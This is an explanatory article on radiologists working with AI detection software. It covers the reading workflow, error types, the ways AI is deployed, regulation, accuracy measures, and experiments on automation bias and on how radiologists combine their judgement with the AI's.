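# How radiologists work with AI to find abnormalities, and what this shows about high-stakes human-AI collaboration

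## How does a radiologist find an abnormality, and where does AI come in?

Radiology is the branch of medicine that looks for disease in images of the inside of the body. The images come from X-rays, ultrasound, magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) and computed tomography (CT), which uses X-rays to build a stack of cross-sectional images. A radiologist is a doctor who interprets these images and writes a report for the doctor who requested them. Many radiologists now work with AI, usually software that has learned from thousands of labelled scans to detect a particular finding, such as a blood clot in the lung or a suspicious mass in the breast. Technology executives at Davos and a White House paper on the economy have mentioned radiology when discussing how AI affects jobs, according to Eadicicco in *This job has become the ultimate case study*. Whether radiology is a good model for other work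 depends a lot on the details of how a scan is read.

### From the request to the signed report

A patient arrives at an emergency department with chest pain and shortness of breath. The doctor suspects a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot that blocks an artery in the lungs, and orders a CT scan of the chest. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) describes what happens next in a large American academic health system. Dye in the bloodstream makes the vessels look bright white on the scan, so a clot appears as a dark gap inside one. The scan, which consists of hundreds of images, joins a queue.

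A resident (a doctor in specialist training) or a fellow (who has finished residency and is training further) may read the scan first and write a preliminary report. An attending, a fully qualified radiologist, then reviews the case, corrects the report where necessary and signs it, taking responsibility for its contents. In this health system, it took 3.6 hours on average to get from order to diagnosis. Speed matters because an embolism kills more than 30% of untreated patients but fewer than 10% of those treated properly.

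At night the order is the same, but the gap between the two readings is much longer. *Interpretation discrepancies of abdominal imaging by on-call radiology residents* describes how, in many teaching hospitals, residents cover the night and attendings review their reports the next morning. The emergency doctor can't wait that long and acts on the resident's preliminary report. In an example from *Clinical impact of diagnostic imaging discrepancy by radiology trainees*, a patient with a headache goes home because the resident read the scan as normal, and up to 36 hours later the final reading shows bleeding inside the skull.

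Dean, Qadi and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy of Provisional Reports by Radiology Residents on Call*, checked how often the morning review changes the resident's report. They examined 993 CT and MRI scans from 21 nights at a hospital trust in Nottingham. Consultants, as attendings are called in Britain, disagreed with the resident's report in 14.5% of cases, and in 5.6% of cases the disagreement could have altered treatment. Four in five of those serious disagreements were about a finding the resident had not mentioned. Two years later, the patients' records showed no harm, possibly because the consultants had caught the errors by morning.

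### Searching, recognising, deciding

Radiologists sometimes fail to report an abnormality that is visible on the screen. Much of what we know about why comes from eye tracking, which records where a radiologist looks and for how long.

People see fine detail only near the point they are looking at. Wu and Wolfe (2019), in *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception*, report that radiologists detect faint lung nodules (small round spots that may be cancer) best within about 3.5 degrees of that point. A thumb held at arm's length covers roughly two degrees, so radiologists have to move their eyes to search an image. In CT, they also have to search in depth by scrolling through a stack of slices. In one experiment with 24 radiologists, some kept their eyes on one part of the lung and scrolled quickly, while others scrolled slowly and looked all over each slice. Wu and Wolfe found too little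 data to recommend either approach.

No radiologist looks at every part of an image, and experts look at less of it than beginners do. In one lung CT study, radiologists searched only 26% of the lung tissue on average, but that portion contained 75% of the nodules. Much of the skill is knowing which areas to skip, though in this study the skipped areas contained the other quarter of the nodules. Readers also can't easily check where they have looked. In experiments with everyday scenes, people were no better at identifying where they had just looked than at guessing where someone else might have looked.

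The radiologist Harold Kundel and the psychologist Calvin Nodine used eye tracking to sort the misses. *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* sets out their method. Radiologists searched chest X-rays for nodules, and for every nodule they missed, the tracker showed how close their gaze had come:

- In a search error the gaze never landed on the nodule.
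- In a recognition error it came within 2.8 degrees but stayed for less than 600 milliseconds, too briefly for the nodule to stand out from its background.
- In a decision error it stayed longer than that, and the radiologist still did not report the nodule.

Search errors made up about 30% of the misses, recognition errors 25% and decision errors 45%. So the radiologists had looked at around 70% of the nodules they missed.

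The exact split is somewhat uncertain. *From “satisfaction of search” to “subsequent search misses”* points out that different abnormalities take different times to recognise, so a single cut-off at 600 milliseconds will misclassify some cases. The split also varies with the type of image. *What do we know about volumetric medical image interpretation* reports relatively few decision errors in a study of lung screening with CT, and almost no search errors in a virtual fly-through of the colon.

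Hospitals don't track radiologists' eyes, so they classify errors differently. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* attributes 60–80% of errors to perception (the radiologist did not identify an abnormality that is visible in hindsight) and 20–40% to misinterpretation of something the radiologist did identify. These figures may be consistent with the 45% for decision errors, because the same error can fall into different categories. If a radiologist looks at a nodule for a full second but leaves it out of the report, the hospital records a failure of perception, while an eye-tracking study would count it as a decision error.

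An AI's mark on the image therefore serves a different purpose in each case. It can draw the radiologist's attention to a spot they never looked at. But if they have already looked and decided that the spot is harmless, the mark is only a second opinion, and they have to decide how much to trust it.

### Five ways to bring in the AI

Hospitals can put the same detection software to work at quite different points in the process.

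In triage, the AI's output determines which scans a radiologist reads first. The embolism software that Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues studied labels each scan positive or negative as it enters the queue. A positive scan moves to the top and triggers a bright orange alert, with a preview of the key slice and a heat map (a coloured overlay) marking the suspicious region. A negative scan keeps its place and gets a grey indicator. Triage can also determine how many people read a case. European breast screening normally uses two radiologists per mammogram (an X-ray of the breast), but a programme could use only one when the software estimates a low risk.

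In concurrent reading, the AI's output is on the screen from the radiologist's first look. It may be a circle around a finding, a heat map, or a number such as a 70% probability of disease. The categories can overlap in practice. The embolism system is a triage tool, but a radiologist who opens a scan from the orange alert has already seen the heat map, and a grey indicator is also a kind of assessment.

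In second-reader use, the radiologist reads the images unaided and only then reveals the software's marks or score. Wu (2026), in *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI*, recommends this for trainees, who can then compare their own reasoning with the software's answer. This takes longer because the radiologist has to go back over the case.

With a drafted report, the software writes out the findings in sentences instead of marking the image, and the radiologist edits and signs them. To check a draft, the radiologist has to search the image for anything the draft leaves out, which is harder than looking at a circled area. Accounts differ on how close this is to routine use. In February 2026, the engineer René Vidal told Eadicicco that automatically filled-in reports were probably still far off. By September, Wu was listing preliminary interpretations among the things that some AI systems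 can already produce.

American regulation has not caught up with AI drafting. In August 2026, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices in the United States, published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, the technology behind chatbots. *FDA In Flux* (Mintz, 2026) reports that one of the agency's concerns is made-up output that looks authentic to the user. *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026) says that the FDA had authorised no generative device as of September 2026.

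The last option is for the software to read scans alone, perhaps only those that look most clearly normal. Its result is final and no radiologist opens the scan, so there is no need to design marks or heat maps. This is financially difficult in the United States because Medicare and Medicaid, the big public insurance programmes, pay for a radiology study only if a licensed physician does the final read, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*.

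### Authorised devices, and the forecast about jobs

The FDA's public list of AI devices had 1,614 entries after its September 2026 update. Mesko counts 1,230 of them, or 76%, under radiology; cardiovascular medicine is second with 154. Press reports from early 2026 give 1,041 out of 1,357, which was correct for an older version of the list. The FDA warns on its *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* page that the list is not comprehensive, because it compiles the list mainly by looking for AI-related terms in its published summaries.

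A place on the list is also weaker evidence than it sounds. For 1,553 of the 1,614 devices, the maker only had to show that its product was substantially equivalent to one already on the market, generally without a new clinical trial. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Lunde (2026) searched trial registers and journals for every device on the earlier list and found that only three had been evaluated on outcomes such as death, illness or readmission to hospital.

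In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who later won a Nobel Prize, famously told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it "completely obvious" that AI would do the job better within five years, or ten at most.

Those ten years have passed, and the United States is short of radiologists. Their number has grown by about 10% over the decade, an economist told Quiroz-Gutierrez, and average pay reached $571,000 in 2025. A recruiting platform, which has an interest in shortages, counted 7,469 open positions in May 2026. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that radiology employment will grow 5% from 2024 to 2034, compared with 3% for all occupations.

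Hinton's forecast about jobs was wrong. He has since said that he spoke too broadly and had only image analysis in mind. Employment figures are nearly useless for testing that narrower claim, because they also rise when an ageing population needs more scans and more Americans have health insurance. Reading images also takes up just 36% of radiologists' time, and only 48% of them used AI in 2025, according to Slashdot's *AI Isn't Replacing Radiologists*, a summary of an article in the magazine *Works in Progress*. Testing the narrower claim requires measuring how well people and software read scans.

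### Measuring a reader

Suppose 1,000 women have a screening mammogram and 5 of them have cancer. The prevalence, which is the share who have the disease, is 0.5%. Suppose also that the reader, either a person or software, has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 98.5%. Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that the reader correctly calls abnormal, so the reader finds 4 of the 5 cancers and misses 1. Specificity is the share of disease-free cases that the reader correctly calls normal, so 1.5% of the 995 women without cancer, about 15, get a false alarm.

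| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 4 | 15 | 19 |
| Not flagged | 1 | 980 | 981 |
| Total | 5 | 995 | 1,000 |

Of the 19 women whom the reader flags, only 4 have cancer, or about one in five, even though the reader classifies 98.4% of all the women correctly. Overall accuracy means very little when disease is rare, because a reader who called every mammogram normal would be right 99.5% of the time and find no cancers.

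The one-in-five figure depends as much on how common the disease is as on the reader. If the same reader saw 1,000 patients of whom 200 were ill, they would correctly flag 160 and raise 12 false alarms, so 93% of their flags would be right.

Sensitivity and specificity also depend on how suspicious a finding must be before the reader calls it abnormal. Most detection software produces a score, and somebody has to choose the threshold above which a score counts as abnormal. A lower threshold catches more cancers but raises more false alarms. To compare readers without fixing a threshold, researchers use the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen woman with cancer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen woman without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1.0 is perfect. Two systems with the same AUC can still perform quite differently at the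 threshold a clinic uses.

All of these numbers depend on knowing which 5 women have cancer. A study's reference standard is whatever it accepts as the right answer. A biopsy, in which a doctor removes some tissue for testing, can show whether a woman with a suspicious mammogram has cancer. For the other women, researchers often wait to see whether a cancer turns up later, and where neither is possible they may ask a panel of experts. The choice of standard can hide errors. In Nottingham, Dean and colleagues counted disagreements with the consultant's report, so they would have missed anything that the resident and the consultant both overlooked.

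The rarity of cancer makes the job hard for both the radiologist and the software. The radiologist in the example sees 199 healthy women for every one with cancer and has to stay alert through all of them. The software could raise a false alarm on any of the 995 healthy women, and only 5 women have a cancer for it to flag. A radiologist using the software therefore has to dismiss most of its flags without dismissing the few that mark a cancer. An article in El Espectador, a Colombian newspaper, describes this difficulty. In the same article, Curtis Langlotz, a radiologist at Stanford, says doctors already ignore about half of the warnings from electronic patient records.

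Rarity also makes screening hard to study. If 1,000 mammograms include 5 cancers, finding all 5 instead of 4 raises sensitivity from 80% to 100%, so a study of ordinary screening needs tens of thousands of women to produce a meaningful result. A cheaper alternative is a reader study, in which radiologists interpret a set of past cases chosen to include far more disease than a clinic would see. Disease is therefore more common than these radiologists are used to, and a flag from the AI is much more likely to be right than it would be in a clinic.

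## Does a radiologist with AI diagnose better than either one alone?

Radiologists often have information about a patient that the software lacks, such as why the doctor ordered the scan, and the software isn't affected by fatigue. Together they could in principle outperform either one alone. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) tested this in a reader study of chest X-rays. Their AI was more accurate than most of the radiologists, but showing them its predictions did not make them more accurate on average. A simple formula that merged the radiologists' probabilities with the AI's did better than the AI alone and better than most of the radiologists. The radiologists and the AI therefore had enough information between them for a better diagnosis, but the radiologists did not manage to use it.

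### The experiment

Agarwal and colleagues recruited 227 professional radiologists to read existing X-rays of 324 patients from Stanford's health system. Most worked for companies that read scans remotely for American hospitals, and 33 were on staff at a hospital group in Vietnam. About 60% had used radiology AI before.

The AI was CheXpert, a model that Stanford researchers trained on 224,316 chest X-rays and published in 2019. It estimates the probability of each finding on a list, using only the image and not the patient's history. Before starting, the radiologists read about CheXpert's performance in earlier research and looked at 50 example X-rays with its predictions. They also had to pass a quiz, which included a question on whether the AI had access to the patient's history.

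The researchers varied whether radiologists saw the AI's predictions and whether they saw the clinical history, meaning the requesting doctor's notes, the patient's vital signs and any laboratory results. This gave four conditions, from the X-ray alone to the X-ray with both. In each condition, the radiologists used a slider to give the probability that a finding was present, and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. The main results cover two broad findings. Airspace opacity is a whitish area where something other than air fills part of the lung. Cardiomediastinal abnormality covers problems with the heart and the central part of the chest.

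A fair comparison is hard to arrange, because radiologists differ in skill and patients differ in difficulty. Ideally the same radiologist would read the same X-ray with and without AI, but they might remember the case. Agarwal and colleagues therefore ran three versions of the experiment:

- 159 radiologists read 60 patients each, 15 in each condition, and never saw a patient twice.
- 33 radiologists read the same 60 patients in all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings of the same patient.
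- 35 radiologists read 50 patients without AI and then read them again with it.

Memory of earlier sessions does not seem to have distorted the results of the version with the two-week gaps. Radiologists' assessments moved towards an AI prediction when it was on the screen, but not when they had seen it only in an earlier session.

To set the reference standard, the researchers asked five chest specialists at Mount Sinai, a hospital in New York, to read every X-ray together with the clinical history. They counted a finding as present if the specialists' average probability was above 50%. Medical records would have been little help, because many chest findings have no definitive test and whether a patient gets further tests depends on what the radiologist first recommended. Accuracy in this experiment therefore means agreement with the five specialists. The main measure is the gap between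 a radiologist's probability and the specialists' verdict. If the radiologist gives a probability of 20% and the specialists judged the finding absent, the gap is 0.20. The average gap was 0.22.

### Closer to the AI, but no more accurate

The AI alone had an AUC of 0.85, better than 78% of the radiologists. The formula that combined the AI's and the radiologist's assessments reached 0.88, better than 86% of the radiologists. The AI's rank varied a lot by finding. It was better than 89% of radiologists at detecting atelectasis (a partly collapsed lung) but better than only 43% at detecting pneumothorax (air trapped around the lung).

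Seeing the AI's predictions moved the radiologists' probabilities 18.3% closer to the AI's, but no closer to the experts' verdicts. The estimated gap between the radiologists and the experts grew by 0.003, which is well within the margin of error. The radiologists also took about 4% longer per patient when they had the AI. Having the patient's clinical history reduced the gap by 4.0%.

Most of these radiologists would have agreed with the experts more closely if they had copied the AI. The AI alone was more accurate than radiologists who could see its prediction when the probability it predicted was below 20%, but radiologists were more accurate than the AI when that probability was in the middle of the range.

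Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, reanalysed the same data with a cruder measure. He counted a reading as correct if the radiologist's probability fell on the same side of 50% as the experts' average. Across 15 findings, accuracy was 90.09% without AI and 90.61% with it. He gives no margin of error for the difference, some of which may come from the 35 radiologists who always had the AI on their second look at a case. Most of the findings are rare, so at the rates Agarwal and colleagues report, someone who called every finding absent would have scored about 94%.

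The average effect in this experiment was close to zero because gains and losses cancelled out. Radiologists' readings improved when the AI gave a probability of disease close to zero. Their readings and follow-up decisions got worse when the probability was in an uncertain range, roughly 20% to 60%. The AI also helped when radiologists had been unsure about a case beforehand, and did harm when they had been confident that nothing was there.

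The losses are harder to explain than the lack of improvement. Extra information should never make a perfectly rational radiologist do worse on average, because they can always ignore it. If radiologists reliably do worse when the AI gives an intermediate probability, they must be misusing that probability.

### Two ways to misjudge a second opinion

To find out what was going wrong, Agarwal and colleagues worked out how a perfect reader would combine the radiologist's assessment with the AI's, then measured how the actual radiologists differed.

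Their formula uses log-odds, a way of writing probabilities that makes it possible to add pieces of evidence together. A probability of 20% corresponds to odds of 0.20 divided by 0.80, or 0.25, and the natural logarithm of 0.25 is −1.39. A probability of 50% has log-odds of zero, and higher probabilities have positive log-odds. The formula is:

*reported log-odds = b × (evidence from the AI) + d × (own log-odds)*

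The radiologist's own log-odds express their belief before seeing the AI's prediction. The evidence from the AI is a log-likelihood ratio, which is positive if the AI's prediction is more typical of patients with the disease and negative if it is more typical of patients without it. The weights b and d describe how much the radiologist relies on each. For a perfect reader, both weights are 1.

One possible mistake is for the radiologist to give the AI the wrong weight relative to their own judgement. Too much weight (b > d) is automation bias, and too little (b < d) is automation neglect.

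Automation neglect, which means giving the AI's evidence too little weight, is safer than giving it too much. Suppose a radiologist puts the probability of disease at 20%, and the AI's evidence should raise it to 24%. A radiologist who gives this evidence half its proper weight will end up at 22%, which is still an improvement on 20%. One who gives it one and a half times its proper weight will end up at 26%. If the rule is to order a follow-up scan at 25% or above, the second radiologist will order a scan that the evidence doesn't justify, but would have correctly decided against it without the AI.

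Underweighting the AI can't cause that kind of error. A radiologist who does it moves towards the right answer but stops short of it. If their decision changes, it changes to the one a perfect reader would make. So automation neglect could explain why the radiologists gained so little from a good AI, but not why some of the AI's predictions made them worse.

Agarwal and colleagues explain that by another mistake, which they call signal dependence neglect. Radiologists treat the AI's opinion as independent evidence, although both opinions rest on the same image. Suppose a radiologist sees a faint shadow in the lung and puts the probability of disease at 20%. The AI's estimate is 40%, which looks like a reason to worry because only 15% of patients have the disease. But the AI's estimate is based on the same shadow, so the radiologist needs to know what the AI usually predicts for X-rays that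 look like this one. If it usually predicts 50%, 40% is mildly reassuring, and the radiologist should lower their own estimate. A radiologist who doesn't consider the overlap will raise it instead.

Agarwal and colleagues couldn't directly observe what a radiologist had noticed in an image, so they instead used the probabilities the same radiologist had given for the same patient without AI. They then trained a machine-learning model to predict the experts' verdict from the radiologist's probabilities and the AI's, which gave them an estimate of the perfect reader's answer in each case.

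The researchers compared three versions of the formula, one that ignores the overlap between the two opinions and two that allow for it. The version that ignores the overlap matched the radiologists' behaviour far better, scoring 3 on the researchers' measure of misfit, against 29 and 32 for the others. In this version, the radiologists gave the AI's evidence about a quarter of its proper weight (b = 0.26), gave their own opinion nearly full weight (d = 0.88), and behaved as if the two didn't overlap. Simple distrust of the technology doesn't seem to explain this, because in a survey at the end, only 16% of the participants thought the AI was inaccurate.

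The researchers also sorted the readings by what the double-counting mistake would do to each of them:

| What a reader who ignores the overlap would do | Share of readings | Change in the gap with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Move in the right direction, without going too far | 25.1% | −0.095 (better) |
| Move in the right direction, but possibly too far | 52.4% | +0.032 (worse) |
| Move in the wrong direction | 22.5% | +0.042 (worse) |

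These three effects add up to almost zero, which matches the average result. The researchers estimate that a perfect reader would have improved in all three groups.

The radiologists lowered their estimates, on average, when the AI's probability was close to zero, and those were the cases in which they improved. This is evidence against a simpler explanation, fear of lawsuits, because a radiologist who is afraid of missing something might raise their estimate whenever the AI's is higher and never lower it. Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether radiologists are bad at combining evidence or just have a mistaken idea of how the AI works, and their experiment can't distinguish the two.

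### A worked example

A hypothetical case illustrates the effect of the estimated weights. The radiologist's own estimate of the probability of disease is 20%, the AI's is 40%, and 15% of patients have the disease.

A probability of 40% has log-odds of −0.405, and a probability of 15% has log-odds of −1.735. If the radiologist ignores the overlap, the AI's prediction seems to provide evidence for disease equal to the difference, 1.33. Suppose the AI usually gives probabilities above 40% to X-rays that this radiologist rates at 20%, so that the evidence is really −0.3.

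| Reader | Log-odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist before seeing the AI's prediction | −1.39 | 20% |
| Typical radiologist in the experiment, with AI | 0.26 × 1.33 + 0.88 × (−1.39) = −0.87 | 29% |
| Radiologist who gives both opinions full weight and ignores the overlap | 1.33 − 1.39 = −0.06 | 49% |
| Perfect reader | −0.30 − 1.39 = −1.69 | 16% |

The typical radiologist raises their estimate from 20% to 29% when they should have lowered it to 16%. If they order follow-up scans at 25% or above, the AI has led to an unnecessary scan. The AI's prediction doesn't cause all of the rise. Because d is below 1, the radiologist gives slightly too little weight to their own opinion, which alone would raise their estimate from 20% to 23%.

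Telling radiologists to trust the AI more could easily backfire in a case like this. A radiologist who gave the AI full weight but still ignored the overlap would arrive at 49%, much further from the right answer. Here, automation neglect reduces the error from double counting. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, most cases should go either to a radiologist without AI or to the AI alone.

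### How well do the findings hold up?

The claim that the AI beat 78% of the radiologists depends heavily on whose opinion counts as correct. Agarwal and colleagues repeated the comparison using the participants' own average opinion, leaving out the radiologist they were scoring. The AI then ranked above only 43% of radiologists when the average came from participants who had seen the clinical history, and above 48% when it came from those who had seen only the X-ray. By that standard, the AI was about as good as a typical radiologist in the study. Neither standard is obviously better, because the five specialists had more expertise but the participants' average pools about 16 opinions per case.

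The AI's effect on the radiologists also depends on the standard. In the most favourable analysis, which used the experts' average probability without rounding it to a yes or no, the AI reduced the gap by about 3%. In the least favourable, which used the participants who had seen only the X-ray, it increased the gap by about 9%. The 9% figure may make the AI look somewhat worse than it is, because radiologists working without AI set that standard, and any move away from the usual unaided opinion counts as an error. Still, the AI produced no large average gain under any of the alternatives, so that finding seems fairly solid.

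The benefit of clinical history looks less certain. The five experts had seen the history, so radiologists who also saw it were more likely to agree with them. When the standard came from participants who had seen only the X-ray, clinical history made no detectable difference. The 4.0% figure therefore probably isn't a reliable measure of how much the history helps. History is probably still useful, because a whitish area in the lung is more likely to be pneumonia if the patient has a persistent cough, and cancer becomes more likely without one.

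The radiologists' stated probabilities may also be inaccurate, since people who say 20% may be right 10% or 30% of the time. To account for this, Agarwal and colleagues converted each radiologist's stated probabilities into the rate at which the experts found disease. With this correction, b rises to 0.60 and d falls to 0.64, so the automation neglect almost disappears. The version of the formula that ignores the overlap still fits best by a wide margin. The evidence that radiologists double count is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they undervalue the AI relative to themselves.

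These estimates also weaken the argument that underweighting the AI is harmless, because the proof requires d to be exactly 1. If radiologists discount their own opinion when they see a second one, they can change a correct decision for that reason alone.

The procedure for estimating the weights has a few other weaknesses. The researchers preregistered their main comparisons, but not how they estimated the formula or chose between its versions. They also had to assume that a radiologist's stated probabilities capture everything in the image that influenced both the radiologist and the AI. If the probabilities entered on the slider left some of it out, the perfect reader's answers would be slightly wrong. The first version of the study, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), appeared in a working-paper series that does not require peer review, and some details of the analysis have changed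 since.

CheXpert is an old model by the standards of 2026, and it's hard to say how a newer one would change the results. A newer model might give fewer middling probabilities, which were the ones that made radiologists less accurate. But a more accurate AI would also make it harder for a radiologist with AI to beat the AI alone.

Finally, no patient's health depended on these readings, but this doesn't seem to have made the radiologists careless. They agreed with the experts about as often as the Stanford radiologists who had originally read the same X-rays as part of patient care, and offering some participants a bonus for accuracy made no measurable difference. But the experiment left out some things that matter in a hospital. None of the patients had an earlier X-ray for comparison, and the participants had little time to get used to the AI.

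In the hospital system that Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues studied, radiologists initially rejected 30% of the blood clots that the AI flagged, but only 12% by the second year. If radiologists change their behaviour this much with experience, a weight of 0.26 may describe only people who are new to a particular tool.

### Other experiments, mostly outside radiology

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments that each measured how well people did alone, how well AI did alone, and how well the two did together. The experiments appeared between 2020 and mid-2023, and the participants included doctors, students and people doing paid tasks online.

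Vaccaro and colleagues compared these different tasks using Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of the scores. A value of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse than whichever was better on its own, the people or the AI, by 0.23. Using only the stronger of the two would therefore have been more accurate on average than combining them.

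This comparison is demanding and may be slightly unfair to the combinations. Measured scores always include some luck, so choosing the better of two after the fact tends to select the luckier one, and that luck makes it harder to beat.

The result depended a lot on who was better to begin with. When the people were better than the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46 on average. When the AI was better, the combination fell short of the AI by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments by Cabrera and colleagues, who used similar participants and an equally accurate AI for different tasks:

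| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. In the bird task, participants could presumably tell when the AI's answer was clearly wrong. In the hotel task, they were barely more accurate than chance, so they had little basis for overruling the AI. This is only a hypothesis, since the pooled experiments weren't set up to test it.

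The chest X-ray experiment fits this pattern in that the AI was better than most of the radiologists, and they did not catch up with it. But the radiologists gained nothing from the AI, while participants in the pooled experiments usually gained a good deal. This may be because the radiologists were already close to the AI's level. Someone guessing at hotel reviews can improve a lot by sometimes copying the AI, but a trained radiologist has less to gain from copying and more often risks spoiling a good judgement of their own.

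The average of −0.23 shouldn't be applied directly to radiology, because the results varied enormously between experiments and Vaccaro and colleagues could explain only some of the variation. The experiments also covered very different kinds of work. About 85% of the results came from tasks in which people chose between fixed options, which is roughly what a radiologist does when deciding whether a finding is present, as Vaccaro and colleagues note in the preprint of their study. About 10% came from tasks in which people created something, such as a text or an image. In those tasks, people working with AI did slightly better than the stronger of the two alone, by 0.19, but with so few results this could be chance.

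Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) offer a newer, more optimistic analysis in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*. They went back to the 74 papers behind the pooled results and found that participants mostly had no chance to learn. In a typical study, participants worked through about 30 cases in a single session, with no practice and no feedback on whether their answers were right. Without this feedback, it's difficult to work out when the AI is reliable.

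Only 10 of the 74 papers included feedback. In those, people with AI did slightly better than the stronger partner alone, by 0.12, whereas in the studies without feedback they did worse by 0.17. Both estimates are uncertain enough that the true effect could be zero. No study randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not, so the studies that provided it may have differed in other ways too. Berger and colleagues call their evidence correlational and say an experiment is needed.

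They also point out that combining independent human and AI judgements with a statistical formula reliably beats either one alone. Agarwal and colleagues' formula, which had an AUC of 0.88, is one example. The difficulty arises when a person has to combine the judgements in their head.

The radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment had very little chance to learn this. Agarwal and colleagues describe the 50 example X-rays with the AI's predictions, but they don't describe any way of telling participants which of their own answers were right. Such feedback would be difficult to provide in a hospital. Berger and colleagues warn that feedback teaches people little when it is late or unreliable, and in radiology it is often both. A biopsy result can take days, and most patients with a normal scan never have a biopsy.

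## What happens when the AI is wrong?

Software that reads medical images can miss a cancer or mark healthy tissue as suspicious. If it marks healthy tissue, the radiologist can look at the spot and decide that it's harmless. But they have to find a missed cancer through their own search, and the lack of a mark seems to suggest that the image is normal.

In a hospital, it can take years to discover that the AI missed a cancer. So researchers study these errors using old cases where they already know the AI is wrong, or they make up the AI's output themselves.

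### A wrong grade next to the image

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested grade that the researchers had chosen but the radiologists believed came from an AI. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

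| Group (average time reading mammograms) | Radiologists | Correct grades when the suggestion was right | Correct grades when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (5 months) | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (13 months) | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (about 11 years) | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The inexperienced radiologists typically rated the AI's accuracy at 9 out of 10 and their own grading skills at 2, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment*. They were also the most likely to follow a suggested grade that was too high.

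These numbers don't measure how much harm the wrong suggestions did, because nobody read the mammograms without the supposed AI. If the inexperienced radiologists would have graded half of them correctly on their own, the right suggestions raised their accuracy by about 30 percentage points and the wrong ones lowered it by about 30. If they would have graded only 25% correctly, the right suggestions raised it by about 55 points and the wrong ones lowered it by only about 5. The 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions may also have been harder than the others.

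The AI seems to have helped a lot when its suggestions were right. In the column for right suggestions, radiologists with five months of practice did almost as well as those with eleven years, which is hard to explain unless the beginners were copying many of the AI's answers.

A wrong grade doesn't necessarily mean a missed cancer. The two lowest grades for a complete examination are "negative" and "benign". A woman given either grade returns to routine screening, so confusing the two wouldn't change her care.

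AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a similar experiment led by Filippo Pesapane, a radiologist in Milan. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms, and the researchers shifted 30% of a real AI's grades by one step. When the altered grade was on the screen from the start, the radiologists followed it in 36% of cases. That is much lower than the error rates in the table, though the two studies count errors differently.

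### The same images with and without AI

In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023), six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions, at least a month apart, and said whether each patient needed a follow-up CT scan. Half of the patients had lung cancer. The radiologists worked without AI in the first session. In the other three, the word "Normal" or "Abnormal" appeared in the corner of each image, and the radiologists believed they were testing a different AI program each time.

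One of the researchers had in fact chosen the labels, 12 of which were wrong. Four X-rays with cancer were labelled "Normal" and eight without it were labelled "Abnormal". The researchers later excluded one radiologist, who had guessed that the study might be about the radiologists' behaviour.

For the four cancers that the AI mislabelled, the remaining five radiologists failed to order a scan in 2.7% of readings without AI and in 21% to 33% with it, depending on how the result appeared. For the eight false alarms, they ordered unnecessary scans in 51% of readings without AI and in 81% to 86% with it. When the AI's label was right, they were more accurate with it than without it.

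In *Automation bias in action* (2026), Taib, Partridge and colleagues had ten readers from Britain's NHS Breast Screening Programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI. Six weeks later, the readers read them again with Lunit, a commercial system that marks suspicious regions and scores each one from 0 to 100. The researchers deliberately included 14 cancers that Lunit missed and 14 healthy women for whom it raised a false alarm. Lunit was right about the other 26 cancers and 6 healthy women.

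On the 14 cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without AI and 39% with it. Alberdi and colleagues (2004) found a similar difference with earlier detection software. Among cancers that the software missed, readers without it recognised 46% and a separate group with it recognised 21%. So the evidence that an AI's misses lead radiologists to miss more disease is fairly consistent, although each experiment is small.

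The evidence on false alarms is mixed. In the Nottingham study, the readers made fewer mistakes on the AI's 14 false alarms when they used the AI than when they didn't, with their specificity rising from 21% to 39%. These cases were so difficult that, without AI, the readers would typically have called back about four in five of these healthy women for further tests.

The scores may explain part of the improvement. The researchers displayed every mark with a score of 10 or more and counted any mark on a healthy woman as a false alarm, but a low score can be reassuring. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reproduces a normal mammogram with three marks, two scoring 35 and one scoring 10. Six of the ten readers marked something suspicious on it without AI, and only two did with AI. A reader already worried about a region might worry less after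 seeing a score of 35. The labels in the chest X-ray experiment couldn't have this effect, because they read "Abnormal" with no indication of degree.

Another possibility is that the Nottingham readers became less willing to call anyone back in the second round. That would lower sensitivity and raise specificity, and both happened. Every reader worked without AI first, so some of the 32-point fall in sensitivity may not be due to the AI.

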